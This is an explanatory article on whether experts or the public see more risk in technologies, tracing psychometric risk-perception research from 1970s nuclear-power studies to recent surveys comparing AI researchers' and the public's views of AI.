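# Do experts or the public see more risk in advanced AI?

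## What did the first studies of experts, laypeople and risk find?

Perceived risk is how risky a person judges something to be, whether they give a rating, a ranking or a probability. Psychologists began to measure it systematically in the 1970s, when people were publicly arguing about nuclear power, pesticides and food additives. Over the following decades, they mostly found that experts rated a technology as less risky than laypeople did. This is the classic pattern in risk perception research, and nuclear power is the standard example.

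Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) seems to fit the pattern badly. Many AI specialists, including some who build the most capable systems, think AI has a high probability of causing a catastrophe. But whether experts see more danger than the public depends on who counts as an expert and on the exact survey question. The older studies had both of these difficulties, even with hazards that scientists understood much better.

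### How psychometric studies work

The field started with the question of how safe is safe enough. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer it by studying the risks people already lived with. He assumed that a society arrives, by trial and error, at a nearly optimal balance between an activity's risks and benefits, so that statistics on both reveal what people accept. He estimated that acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They also accepted about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that brought the same benefit. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein trace their work to doubts about Starr's assumptions. People may live with a risk because they have no say in it,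 so the alternative was to ask them what risks they find acceptable.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) surveyed members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation) in Oregon and their husbands. It was a psychometric study, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities so that researchers can measure patterns in perceived risk. Participants rated 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations and power mowers to handguns and nuclear power.

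The task took participants about 90 minutes on average when Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with nearly the original wording. Some participants judge risk and others judge benefit. Those judging risk consider the chance of dying from each of the 30 activities and ignore its benefits. They put the activities in order, give the least risky one a score of 10 and scale the rest to it, so that 20 means twice as risky and 200 means twenty times as risky. Participants then say whether each activity's present level of risk is acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Finally, they rate every activity from 1 to 7 on nine qualities.

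| Quality of the risk | A score of 1 means | A score of 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary |
| Immediacy | immediate death or injury | delayed |
| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known |
| Knowledge in science | known precisely | not known |
| Control through skill or care | uncontrollable | controllable |
| Newness | new | old |
| Deaths per event | one at a time (chronic) | large numbers at once (catastrophic) |
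| Gut reaction | people think about it calmly | great dread |
| Severity of a mishap | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal |

Many of these ratings overlap, so researchers simplify them with factor analysis. This method finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together across hazards and replaces each group with a single score, called a factor. For example, if the hazards that people call involuntary are nearly always the ones they call uncontrollable, one score can stand for both ratings with little loss of information.

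The nine qualities were grouped into two factors. Dread covers risks that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary, and that frighten them at gut level. Unfamiliarity, which researchers usually call "unknown risk", covers risks that are new, slow to show their effects, and poorly known both to science and to the people exposed. In the 1978 data, involuntariness was associated with unfamiliarity, but Fox-Glassman and Weber's newer data showed that involuntariness and lack of control contributed more strongly to dread. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

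Laypeople's risk ratings depend far more on dread than on unfamiliarity. Slovic and colleagues report that the higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier laypeople judge it and the more strictly they want government to regulate it. Unfamiliarity is only weakly related to their ratings, so novelty alone would be no reason to expect laypeople to rate a technology such as AI as high-risk.

### Three lay groups and fifteen experts

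The comparison that made the classic pattern famous came a year later, in *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979). The study asked four groups to rate the risks of the 30 activities: League members, college students, business and professional people from a club called the Active Club, and 15 people from around the United States who worked professionally on risk assessment. Later researchers questioned whether this last group, which was small and mixed, could represent "experts".

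| Group | People | Rank of nuclear power among 30 activities | Correlation of risk ratings with annual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 40 | 1 | 0.62 |
| College students | 30 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 25 | 8 | 0.56 |
| Experts | 15 | 20 | 0.92 |

The gap on nuclear power is enormous, but even in this founding study the experts did not see less risk in everything. They ranked police work and mountain climbing as much less risky than the lay groups did, but electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier. The lay groups also disagreed with each other. All three thought motorcycles, cars and handguns very risky and vaccinations and home appliances fairly safe, but the Active Club was much less worried about pesticides and spray cans than the other two, and the students were unusually wary of contraceptives.

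Each participant scored every item against the least risky one on the list, so the results show the order of the hazards but little about their absolute levels of risk. The experts as a group ranked nuclear power 20th, below nineteen other activities, but they could still have thought reactors too dangerous.

In August 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber ran their version of the study with 83 people from an online labour market, and the rank order of risks was practically the same as almost 40 years earlier. Nuclear power came second, behind handguns. They recruited no separate expert group, so their study doesn't show whether the gap between experts and laypeople had also lasted.

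The correlations in the last column of the table gave the researchers their first clue to why the groups differed. For 25 of the 30 activities, they found technical estimates of annual deaths in the United States and compared these with each group's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings and deaths fell on a straight line, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. The square of the correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that goes along with variation in deaths, which was about 85 per cent for the experts and between 25 and 38 per cent for the lay groups. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the experts treated "risk" as another word for annual deaths.

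The 0.92 is a reasonable measure of accuracy for handguns or commercial aviation, where officials count the victims. Nuclear power had no such count. Its death estimate came from models of processes that engineers understood incompletely, so an expert who agreed with it was agreeing with other experts. The main source on reactor accidents at the time was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. A review committee later said it was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, but could not say by how much. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites that review among several cases of expert overconfidence. In another case, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had an even chance of containing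 the answer, but all seven ranges missed it.

### What laypeople knew about deaths

The same researchers had already tested whether students and League members knew which causes of death were common and which were rare, and on the whole they did. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) had them judge the frequency of 41 causes of death. In one version, participants learned that motor accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the other 40 causes.

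Participants overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, and homicides as many as strokes, when diseases killed about 15 times as many people as accidents and strokes about 11 times as many as homicides. Slovic and colleagues attribute much of this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event frequent when examples come easily to mind. Homicides come to mind more easily than diabetes deaths because they make the news. In two newspapers from opposite coasts, the number of deaths reported from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with participants' estimates, and the correlation was stronger when the researchers controlled for the true frequencies. They added that the influence might run the other way, with people's concerns shaping what newspapers print.

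People's ranking of the risks was more stable than their estimates of the number of deaths. When the researchers gave people the 1,000 annual deaths from electrocution as a starting point, instead of the 50,000 from motor accidents, most estimates dropped, some by as much as a factor of five. The ranking has also held up in much larger samples. Friedman (2014) asked 3,000 people to compare pairs of risks from a set of 100 life-threatening ones, and found a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual mortality.

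Ignorance of death rates therefore explains only part of the gap. Laypeople's estimates of annual deaths were somewhat like the technical ones, but their judgments of "risk" differed from their own death estimates. Opponents of nuclear power, for example, recognised that it had killed few people so far.

Slovic and colleagues thought that people's expectation of disaster could account for much or all of the mismatch between perceived risk and average deaths for nuclear power. They asked people to estimate the deaths from each activity in an average year, and then how many times higher the toll would be in a disastrous one. For nuclear power, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths,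 and that the odds against such an accident in the coming year, with 100 reactors running, were about two million to one. The expectation of disaster explained less of the mismatch across the whole list of activities, because few of the others can kill thousands of people at once.

The nine qualities explained most of the remaining variation. Four factors together predicted the risk ratings of League members and students almost perfectly, with a multiple correlation of 0.95: estimated deaths in a normal year, the disaster multiplier, dread, and the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities, even though the experts described the hazards in much the same terms as everyone else did. They too could see that nuclear power, for example, was more catastrophic in kind than swimming, but they did not count this when they rated its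 risk.

### Two meanings of one word

Slovic (1987) gathered these results in *Perception of Risk*, an article in the journal *Science*, and gave them the interpretation that has stuck. Experts and laypeople, on this reading, often disagree about risk because they mean different things by it. Experts mean expected deaths. Laypeople mean that and more: whether the harm could come all at once, whether anyone can control it, whether it threatens future generations. Reciting death statistics to a worried public will then settle very little, since the statistics answer a question the public was not asking. (Slovic also drew conclusions about what regulators owe the public.)

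The best evidence for this reading is that the same people gave one answer about deaths and another about risk. If they had merely been misinformed, both answers should have been wrong. But the reading doesn't explain all of the disagreement over nuclear power. Someone who expects 100,000 deaths from a reactor accident and someone who thinks the worst credible toll is 3,300 disagree about reactors, not about the meaning of a word, and at most one of them is right. People differed both in what they meant by "risk" and in what they believed about the facts, and a single rating of "risk" cannot separate the two.

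The 0.95 correlation comes from group averages across a list of hazards, and Slovic and colleagues themselves raised the question of whether such patterns hold for one person thinking about one hazard. The correlation also doesn't show cause, since people might rate nuclear power as risky because they dread it, or dread it because it seems risky. The two-factor map also depends partly on the method. When the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people directly how similar hazards were, people judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the individual qualities were very different from theirs.

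### Likely, bad, acceptable

A rating of "risk" can include at least three judgments: how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and whether it is acceptable. In the reactor figures, the likelihood is one chance in two million per year and the severity is 3,300 deaths. Multiplying them gives an expected toll of less than two deaths per thousand years, and the experts of 1979 seem to have thought about risk in roughly this way. Two people could accept both numbers and still disagree about whether to build the plant, because one of them minds a sudden mass accident more than the same number of deaths spread over centuries, or sees less need for the electricity.

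Participants in psychometric studies judge whether a risk is acceptable separately from how large it is, and they tend to say that the present risk of most activities is too high. They also tolerate more risk from activities they find highly beneficial, as Starr had supposed. Friedman found that people's beliefs about how many die from a hazard explained relatively little of what they wanted done about it. Their views on the status of the victims and the proper role of government explained more. So a person's policy preference is a poor guide to the probability they have in mind, and vice versa.

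The distinction matters for AI because surveys measure different parts of risk. A question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction fixes the severity and measures only likelihood. Answers to a question about how worried people are about AI may mix likelihood, severity and acceptability in unknown proportions. Comparing an expert's percentage with a citizen's level of worry would repeat the confusion of the 1970s.

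### The groups in AI studies, and their averages

Four groups appear in the research on AI. AI researchers are people who publish or work in the field, most of whom do not specialise in safety. AI safety specialists are people whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI. Superforecasters are people with accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and they usually have no special knowledge of AI. The public is usually a sample of adults from one country. None of the first three groups closely matches the experts in *Rating the Risks*, who assessed hazards for a living. Many AI researchers, by contrast, are judging a technology that they help to make.

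Members of each group also disagree with one another, often by a great deal, so the choice of average matters. Suppose seven researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 30 and 92 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 per cent. The mean, the sum divided by the number of people, is 20 per cent. If the most worried researcher comes down from 92 to 50, the mean falls to 14 per cent and the median stays the same. Answers like these, mostly low with a few very high, are called skewed, and either average is a truthful summary of them. But if one group's median is compared with another's mean, a gap can appear between two groups that gave identical answers.

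## How reliable was that finding, and had it reversed before AI?

In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed all nine empirical studies published by then that compared experts' judgments of risk with laypeople's. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. Most of the studies had reported that experts saw less risk, but Rowe and Wright argued that weak methods and differences in background made it impossible to attribute the gap to expertise.

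### The nine studies

The experts in these studies were a varied group that included toxicologists, nuclear scientists, aquatic scientists, computer scientists, managers who prevent losses in North Sea oil and gas production, and the fifteen risk assessors of the founding study. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, name two studies in which experts and laypeople largely agreed: the oil and gas study, and one in which undergraduates rated countries' political risk much as professional analysts did.

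The founding study only partly fits the classic pattern. Its experts ranked nuclear power far lower than laypeople did, but they gave 26 of the 30 hazards higher risk scores than any of the three lay groups did. The scoring system may explain the higher scores. Participants gave the least risky activity a 10 and scored the others relative to it, and the experts' scores covered a much wider range. Suppose an expert thinks the worst hazard is 1,000 times as risky as the mildest, and a layperson thinks it is 50 times as risky. The expert scores the worst hazard 10,000 and the layperson scores it 500, but they may still think it equally dangerous and disagree only about the mildest hazard.

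Wright and colleagues also doubt that its fifteen experts were experts in the relevant sense. The hazards they rated ranged from mountain climbing to spray cans and nuclear power, and probably none of them had specialist knowledge of them all. In other studies, the problem was that researchers identified experts by their jobs. People with a senior post or a doctorate are usually called experts, but neither qualification proves that they judge risk accurately.

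A later Dutch study, cited in *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004), illustrates the demographic problem. It concerned the millennium bug, a computer fault that many people feared would cause failures at the start of 2000. Among the experts, 93 per cent were men and 88 per cent were highly educated, compared with 63 and 41 per cent of the laypeople. The experts were also ten years younger on average. Sex and education are both associated with perceived risk, so a comparison like this one is partly between highly educated men and everybody else. None of the nine studies had matched its groups on such characteristics.

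Matching also has a drawback, as Thomson and colleagues point out. Computer experts at the time were typically young, educated men, so a sample that balanced the sexes would have represented the profession less well. Researchers need matched groups to learn whether expertise itself lowers perceived risk. But if a government only wants to know whether its advisers see less danger than its citizens do, whatever the reason, the unmatched comparison is the relevant one.

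### A matched test with helicopter pilots

Thomson and colleagues then ran a comparison that addressed most of these objections. They recruited 36 experienced helicopter pilots and 28 trainees, all Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and army aviation school. The experienced pilots had flown an average of 2,412 hours and the trainees 55. Both groups rated 13 kinds of incident from 0 (no risk) to 100 (maximum risk).

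The pilots gave significantly lower ratings to five of the 13:

| Incident | Pilots' mean rating | Trainees' mean rating | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning strike | 48.5 | 68.9 | 0% |
| Electric system failure | 29.6 | 49.8 | 0% |
| Main rotor blade failure | 60.4 | 76.9 | 2.5% |
| Birdstrike | 30.3 | 46.3 | 0% |
| Hydraulic system failure | 49.4 | 60.2 | 7.4% |

The differences on the other eight were small enough to be due to chance, and on four of those the pilots' average was higher. So a gap between experts and novices remained after the matching, but mostly for incidents that hardly ever happened. The last column suggests that the pilots had good reason to be calmer about these.

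Across all 13 incidents, the pilots' ratings had a mean correlation of 0.29 with how often each incident occurred, while the trainees' had a correlation of about zero. Even 0.29 is low, partly because the pilots, unlike the fifteen experts in the founding study, did not equate risk with a count. Among equally common incidents, they gave higher ratings to those they thought more likely to injure or kill someone.

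The test has limits. The pilots were on average eleven years older than the trainees, who were hardly laypeople, since they were taking courses in flight safety and emergencies. Thomson and colleagues suspect that the courses may have inflated the trainees' ratings, because instructors discuss very rare accidents about as much as common ones, which makes the rare ones easy to recall.

The participants also chose between a cautious and a risky action in five imaginary situations, such as whether to divert a helicopter with a failed generator far off its route to collect casualties. Those with more flying hours chose the risky action more often (a correlation of 0.42). Experience was associated with accepting more risk as well as with rating some risks lower.

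### When experts judge risk more accurately

Before this study, researchers had seldom checked whether the experts' lower ratings were right. Wright and colleagues note that the belief that experts are more accurate rested on the founding study alone, where the experts' ratings followed annual deaths much more closely than laypeople's did. But no one had told the laypeople that their answers would be judged against deaths.

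In a fairer test, Wright, Bolger and Rowe asked students and life insurance underwriters, whose job is to assess applicants' risk of dying, to estimate how likely various potentially lethal events were and how often they proved fatal. Both groups put the events in roughly the right order but overestimated the probabilities, and the students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters did better at judging how many times more deaths one event caused than another, but both groups underestimated these ratios.

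Wright and colleagues explain this result in terms of what they call learnability. People learn to judge probabilities well when they have good data and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters have both, and for some kinds of weather their probability forecasts have been better than the available statistical methods. An underwriter may wait twenty years to learn that an applicant was a bad risk, and in the meantime trainers mark junior underwriters by how closely they agree with senior ones. Specialists who estimate the risk of major nuclear accidents may get no feedback at all. Wright and colleagues argue that nobody should assume specialists in such fields estimate probabilities better than other people.

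Thomson and colleagues qualify this by noting that although helicopter accidents are rare, a committee investigates each one and sends its report to every unit, so pilots can learn from other people's accidents. Studying a few events in detail can partly replace frequent feedback, if at least a few have occurred.

### Own field, own responsibility, own employer

Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argues for a narrower version of the classic pattern, in which experts rate risks as drastically smaller than the public does only when they are responsible for managing those risks. Otherwise, he argues, experts see about as much risk as the public does, and for similar reasons.

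CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) summarises a 1994 study by Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg that included specialists in nuclear waste and ionising radiation. The specialists gave low ratings to every hazard connected with nuclear technology, but they rated radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, as high as the public did. Knowing about radiation had evidently not led them to rate all of its risks as low. This fits Sjöberg's account, since nuclear engineers are not responsible for radon. A simpler explanation is that the specialists may have rated radon higher because it does more harm, as it is a known cause of lung cancer.

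A Canadian survey is harder to reconcile with Sjöberg. In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues compared replies from 150 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology with telephone interviews of 1,506 Canadian adults. For 36 of the 38 items, the public was more likely than the toxicologists to say "high risk". Many of the items, such as crime, AIDS and motor accidents, were outside the toxicologists' field and responsibilities. Demographics may explain part of the gap, since about three-quarters of the toxicologists were men, and the women among them rated hazards as moderate or high risks more often.

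Still, some of the gap between experts and the public over chemicals came from differences in knowledge. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, reports the main results of an earlier American survey that compared 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists judge harm by dose. They regard any substance as harmful in a large enough amount and most as harmless in a small enough one. Laypeople tended to sort chemicals into safe and dangerous, and to expect harm from even slight contact with the dangerous ones. Fewer than half of the Portland residents recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. The experts were better informed on this point, and matching the two groups demographically would not change that.

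The toxicologists were much less united about their own methods. In Canada, 66 per cent of them agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. Only 51 per cent agreed that a chemical that had caused cancer in animals would cause cancer in people, a nearly even split. Among the public, agreement rose from 60 per cent on the first question to 82 per cent on the second.

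Experts' opinions also varied with their employer. Neil and colleagues found that American toxicologists who worked in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. The industry toxicologists were also somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests are valid in general, but they tended to be less confident when a test had found evidence of cancer. That pattern is hard to explain by a consistent scientific view of animal testing, and it suits the interests of chemical companies. The survey could not establish whether working in industry had changed toxicologists' opinions or whether those who already thought chemicals were benign had been more willing to work there.

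Experts' views of risk also differ by discipline. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) reports a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, mainly nuclear waste. Life scientists tended to see greater risks from nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. A survey of mainly physicists would therefore show a larger gap between scientists and a worried public than a survey of mainly biologists.

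### Biotechnology and nanotechnology

The classic pattern held up well for biotechnology. *Expert and Public Perception of Risk from Biotechnology* (Savadori, Savio and Nicotra, 2004) compared experts with members of the public on a series of applications, and the public rated every one riskier than the experts did. Both groups considered uses in food riskier than uses in medicine.

Research on nanotechnology, which means engineering materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, has produced two results that seem to conflict. In *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007) gave 375 laypeople and 46 experts short descriptions of 20 nanotechnology applications and three others. The laypeople perceived greater risks than the experts, although both groups rated asbestos as much riskier than any nanotechnology application.

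*Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) found a partial reversal, in which experts rated some risks higher than laypeople did. The researchers put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults by telephone and 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers by post. They chose the scientists with unusual care. To get people with a record in the field, they searched more than 90,000 publications and picked out the roughly 1,000 scientists in the United States whose work other researchers had cited at least five times.

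Each survey asked about seven possible harms. The public was more worried about five: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, loss of jobs and self-replicating robots. The scientists were more worried about the other two, pollution and new health problems. They were also more optimistic about the benefits, so general pessimism about their field doesn't explain their greater concern about health.

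Scheufele and colleagues attribute the difference to scientists and the public having followed different debates. Scientists and officials had been discussing for some time how little research existed on the toxicity of nanomaterials. In 2006 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering called for more of it, and American regulators held public hearings. Newspapers gave this little attention and mostly described nanotechnology favourably, so most people had no particular reason to connect it with pollution or illness. The explanation is plausible, but the surveys did not test it directly.

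The two nanotechnology studies differ in country and sampling (Siegrist's experts were a small convenience sample in Switzerland). The most useful difference is that Siegrist and colleagues asked about the risk of whole applications, while Scheufele and colleagues asked about separate kinds of harm. A person can think, without contradiction, that a technology is fairly safe overall and that one of its dangers deserves more attention than it gets. Averaging Scheufele's seven items into a single score would have hidden the reversal on health and pollution, and could easily have led someone to report that the classic pattern held.

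### Climate change

Climate change is a larger and longer-lasting reversal. Climate scientists have warned for decades of severe harm from greenhouse gases, while a substantial part of the public, especially in the United States, has seen the danger as distant or exaggerated. As with nanomaterials, specialists see the evidence first. It consists of models and long series of measurements, which people don't encounter in everyday life.

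Climate scientists, unlike nuclear engineers, study a hazard that other people produce and that they are not responsible for managing. If Sjöberg is right that responsibility makes experts rate a risk lower, this effect should not lower climate scientists' ratings. Such distance is not necessary for experts to be concerned, however, since the scientists in Scheufele's study worked on nanotechnology themselves and were concerned about its health effects.

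### Conditions to check against AI

The older comparisons suggest that several conditions affected which group saw more risk. Only one or two studies support most of these conditions, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as general rules.

- The classic pattern held most clearly when experts gave a general rating to a technology in their own field, as with biotechnology, and above all when they were responsible for managing its risks.
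- Among experts, those who worked for the industry concerned saw the least danger. Life scientists saw more danger in nuclear power than physicists and engineers did, so the mix of employers and disciplines in a sample could widen or narrow the gap.
- The gap shrank to a minority of items when experts and novices had the same sex, nationality and education.
- Reversals appeared on specific harms that specialists were already debating and that most of the public had heard little about.
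- Reversals also appeared where specialists studied a hazard that other people were producing.

Many AI researchers work for the companies that build the technology, which should lower their ratings of its risk. But AI catastrophe, meaning mass harm caused by AI, is one specific danger among many, and specialists were arguing about it years before it was common in the news. The older evidence therefore suggests that AI researchers could be calmer than the public about AI in general but more alarmed about catastrophe.

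## Do AI experts worry less than the public about AI in general?

When researchers ask for an overall opinion of AI, experts are clearly less worried than the public, which fits the classic pattern. The two groups' views are much closer on particular harms, such as false information and biased decisions. Most of the gap in overall opinion comes from differences in how much good they expect AI to do.

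### Overall opinions

The best-known comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. It drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and 1,013 of those living in the United States responded. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so these experts are a broader group than AI researchers.

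Among the public, 51 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 per cent of the experts. Only 11 per cent of the public were more excited than concerned, compared with 47 per cent of the experts. About three-quarters of the experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. A third of the public were unsure.

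As in the older studies, part of the gap could come from the experts being mostly men. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same report, shows that men were more enthusiastic than women in both groups, and its percentages imply that roughly seven in ten of the experts were men. But 36 per cent of the female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 22 per cent of the men in the public. If half of the experts had been women, about 50 per cent of experts would have expected a positive effect instead of 56, still roughly three times the public's 17 per cent. Sex therefore explains little of this gap. Education and income might explain more, since the experts were compared with American adults as a whole.

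Experts' views also varied with where they worked, as toxicologists' views had. Sixty per cent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies.

Three other surveys can be used to check these results. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses, collected in June and July 2024, from people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server. They took some questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public so that they could compare the answers. The comparison is rough because the respondents came from 92 countries, although those based in Britain answered much like the rest.

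The second survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public regularly answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers its eighth wave, from April and May 2026. The third survey, reported in Loakman and Lin's *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), is much smaller. In 2025, 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 other people, mostly Europeans, answered its questions.

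| Survey | Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 42% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 (public: 2023) | The risks of AI outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| Loakman and Lin, 2025 | AI's long-term effect on society is negative | 51% | 77% |

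The experts are more favourable in every row, but the size of the gap varies widely. The experts in the first two rows gave almost the same answer two years apart, while the public's share was 25 points higher in LEAP. Public opinion may have improved in the meantime, but the samples also differ. LEAP's public group consists largely of especially active participants in earlier research. Weighting can make such a group match the population in age or sex, but not in interest in AI.

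Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people exchange survey responses, which may have attracted people with strong views. Only a third of the practitioners they surveyed viewed AI's long-term effect favourably, compared with 56 per cent of experts in Pew's survey. Among the public, 10 per cent did, which was also lower than in Pew's survey. The surveys agree that experts are more optimistic than the public, but they don't reliably show how optimistic either group is.

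People who don't work in AI can also be optimistic about it. In LEAP, 69.8 per cent of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, a larger share than among the AI experts.

### Particular harms

Experts look more like the public when researchers ask about one harm at a time. These are the shares who told Pew Research Center that they were extremely or very concerned:

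| Possible harm | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |

The public was also more concerned than the experts about AI impersonating people and about the misuse of personal data, but at least six in ten experts were highly concerned about each. The gap on jobs was by far the largest, though it reversed for truck drivers. While 64 per cent of the public and 39 per cent of the experts expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs over 20 years, 33 per cent of the public and 62 per cent of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers.

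This is probably because experts think more highly of self-driving technology than the public does. About half of them thought the AI of 2024 would do a better job than people who drive for a living, compared with 19 per cent of the public. Someone who doubts that a machine can drive a truck has little reason to worry about truck drivers' jobs. People who think AI is more capable may therefore worry more about the harms that depend on its capability, even if they are more positive about AI overall.

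O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers around the world, and the Office for National Statistics surveyed the British public. Both groups chose negative effects of AI from a list, and their top three were the same: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction. Loakman and Lin's two groups also shared their main areas of concern, with the reliability of information at the top. These similar rankings suggest that the groups probably have at least some of the same dangers in mind, though they may not worry equally about each.

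In the LEAP survey, 68.4 per cent of the experts and 66.7 per cent of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Pew had found a 20-point gap on a similar subject, but it asked how concerned people were, while LEAP asked what they expected to happen. Experts may expect this harm about as often as the public does but be less troubled by it. They may also have become more pessimistic between 2024 and 2026, as more people began to use AI for companionship. The results cannot separate these explanations, because neither survey included both questions.

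Experts and the public nearly agree on regulation. In Pew Research Center's surveys, 56 per cent of the experts and about six in ten adults were more worried that the US government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. Most people in both groups had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, or in companies to develop it responsibly. The experts were three times as likely as the public to expect good from AI, but they shared several of the public's concerns, and people can want a promising technology regulated because of particular dangers.

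### High risk and high benefit together

Asking people whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits can hide agreement about the risks. Suppose two people both think the risks are high, but only one thinks the benefits are even higher. The other will say that the risks outweigh the benefits and will look more worried. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring risk and benefit separately.

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) did so in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*. The scientists, 2,352 authors of AI papers at American institutions, had answered in spring 2022, and the members of the American public in 2020. Both groups rated how likely AI was to have various good and bad effects, from strengthening the economy to threatening personal liberties. Bao and colleagues then used a statistical method that sorts respondents into classes with similar patterns of answers.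 O'Donovan and colleagues report the share of each group in each class:

| Class | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | high | high | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Sceptical | high | low | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Positive | low | high | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | medium | medium | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | low | low | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The most common attitude among the scientists was ambivalence, which meant seeing both high risks and high benefits. They were about twice as likely as the public to be ambivalent. The two groups were about equally likely to see high risks, at 50 per cent of the scientists and 47 per cent of the public (the ambivalent and sceptical classes combined). The scientists were much more likely to see high benefits, at 62 per cent compared with 26 per cent of the public (the ambivalent and positive classes combined).

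The average ratings show the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain), the scientists rated the five possible benefits 0.4 to 1.5 points higher than the public did. On the five risks, the groups never differed by more than 0.3 points, and neither was consistently higher. For example, the scientists' average for AI giving some people too much power was 5.2, and the public's was 5.1. Both surveys were done before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They were two years apart, which makes small differences hard to interpret, but timing is unlikely to explain why the groups differed so much more on benefits than on risks.

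More recent surveys also find the largest differences on benefits. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, fewer than 1 per cent of researchers thought that AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the British public. When Loakman and Lin asked in which areas of society AI did more good than harm, 56 per cent of the public chose none of the listed areas, compared with 21 per cent of practitioners. Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, names medical care, schools, jobs and the economy as the areas where optimism differs most in Pew's data. Elections and news are exceptions, as only about one in ten people in either of Pew's groups expected AI to have a good effect there.

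### How much weight people give to risk

Experts and the public could also differ in how strongly risk affects their overall opinion. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, a psychometric study of 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs, acting according to moral principles, or seeing humans as a threat. Each participant rated 15 randomly selected scenarios on six-point scales for how likely each was within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it if it came true. The researchers treat the last rating as the scenario's overall value.

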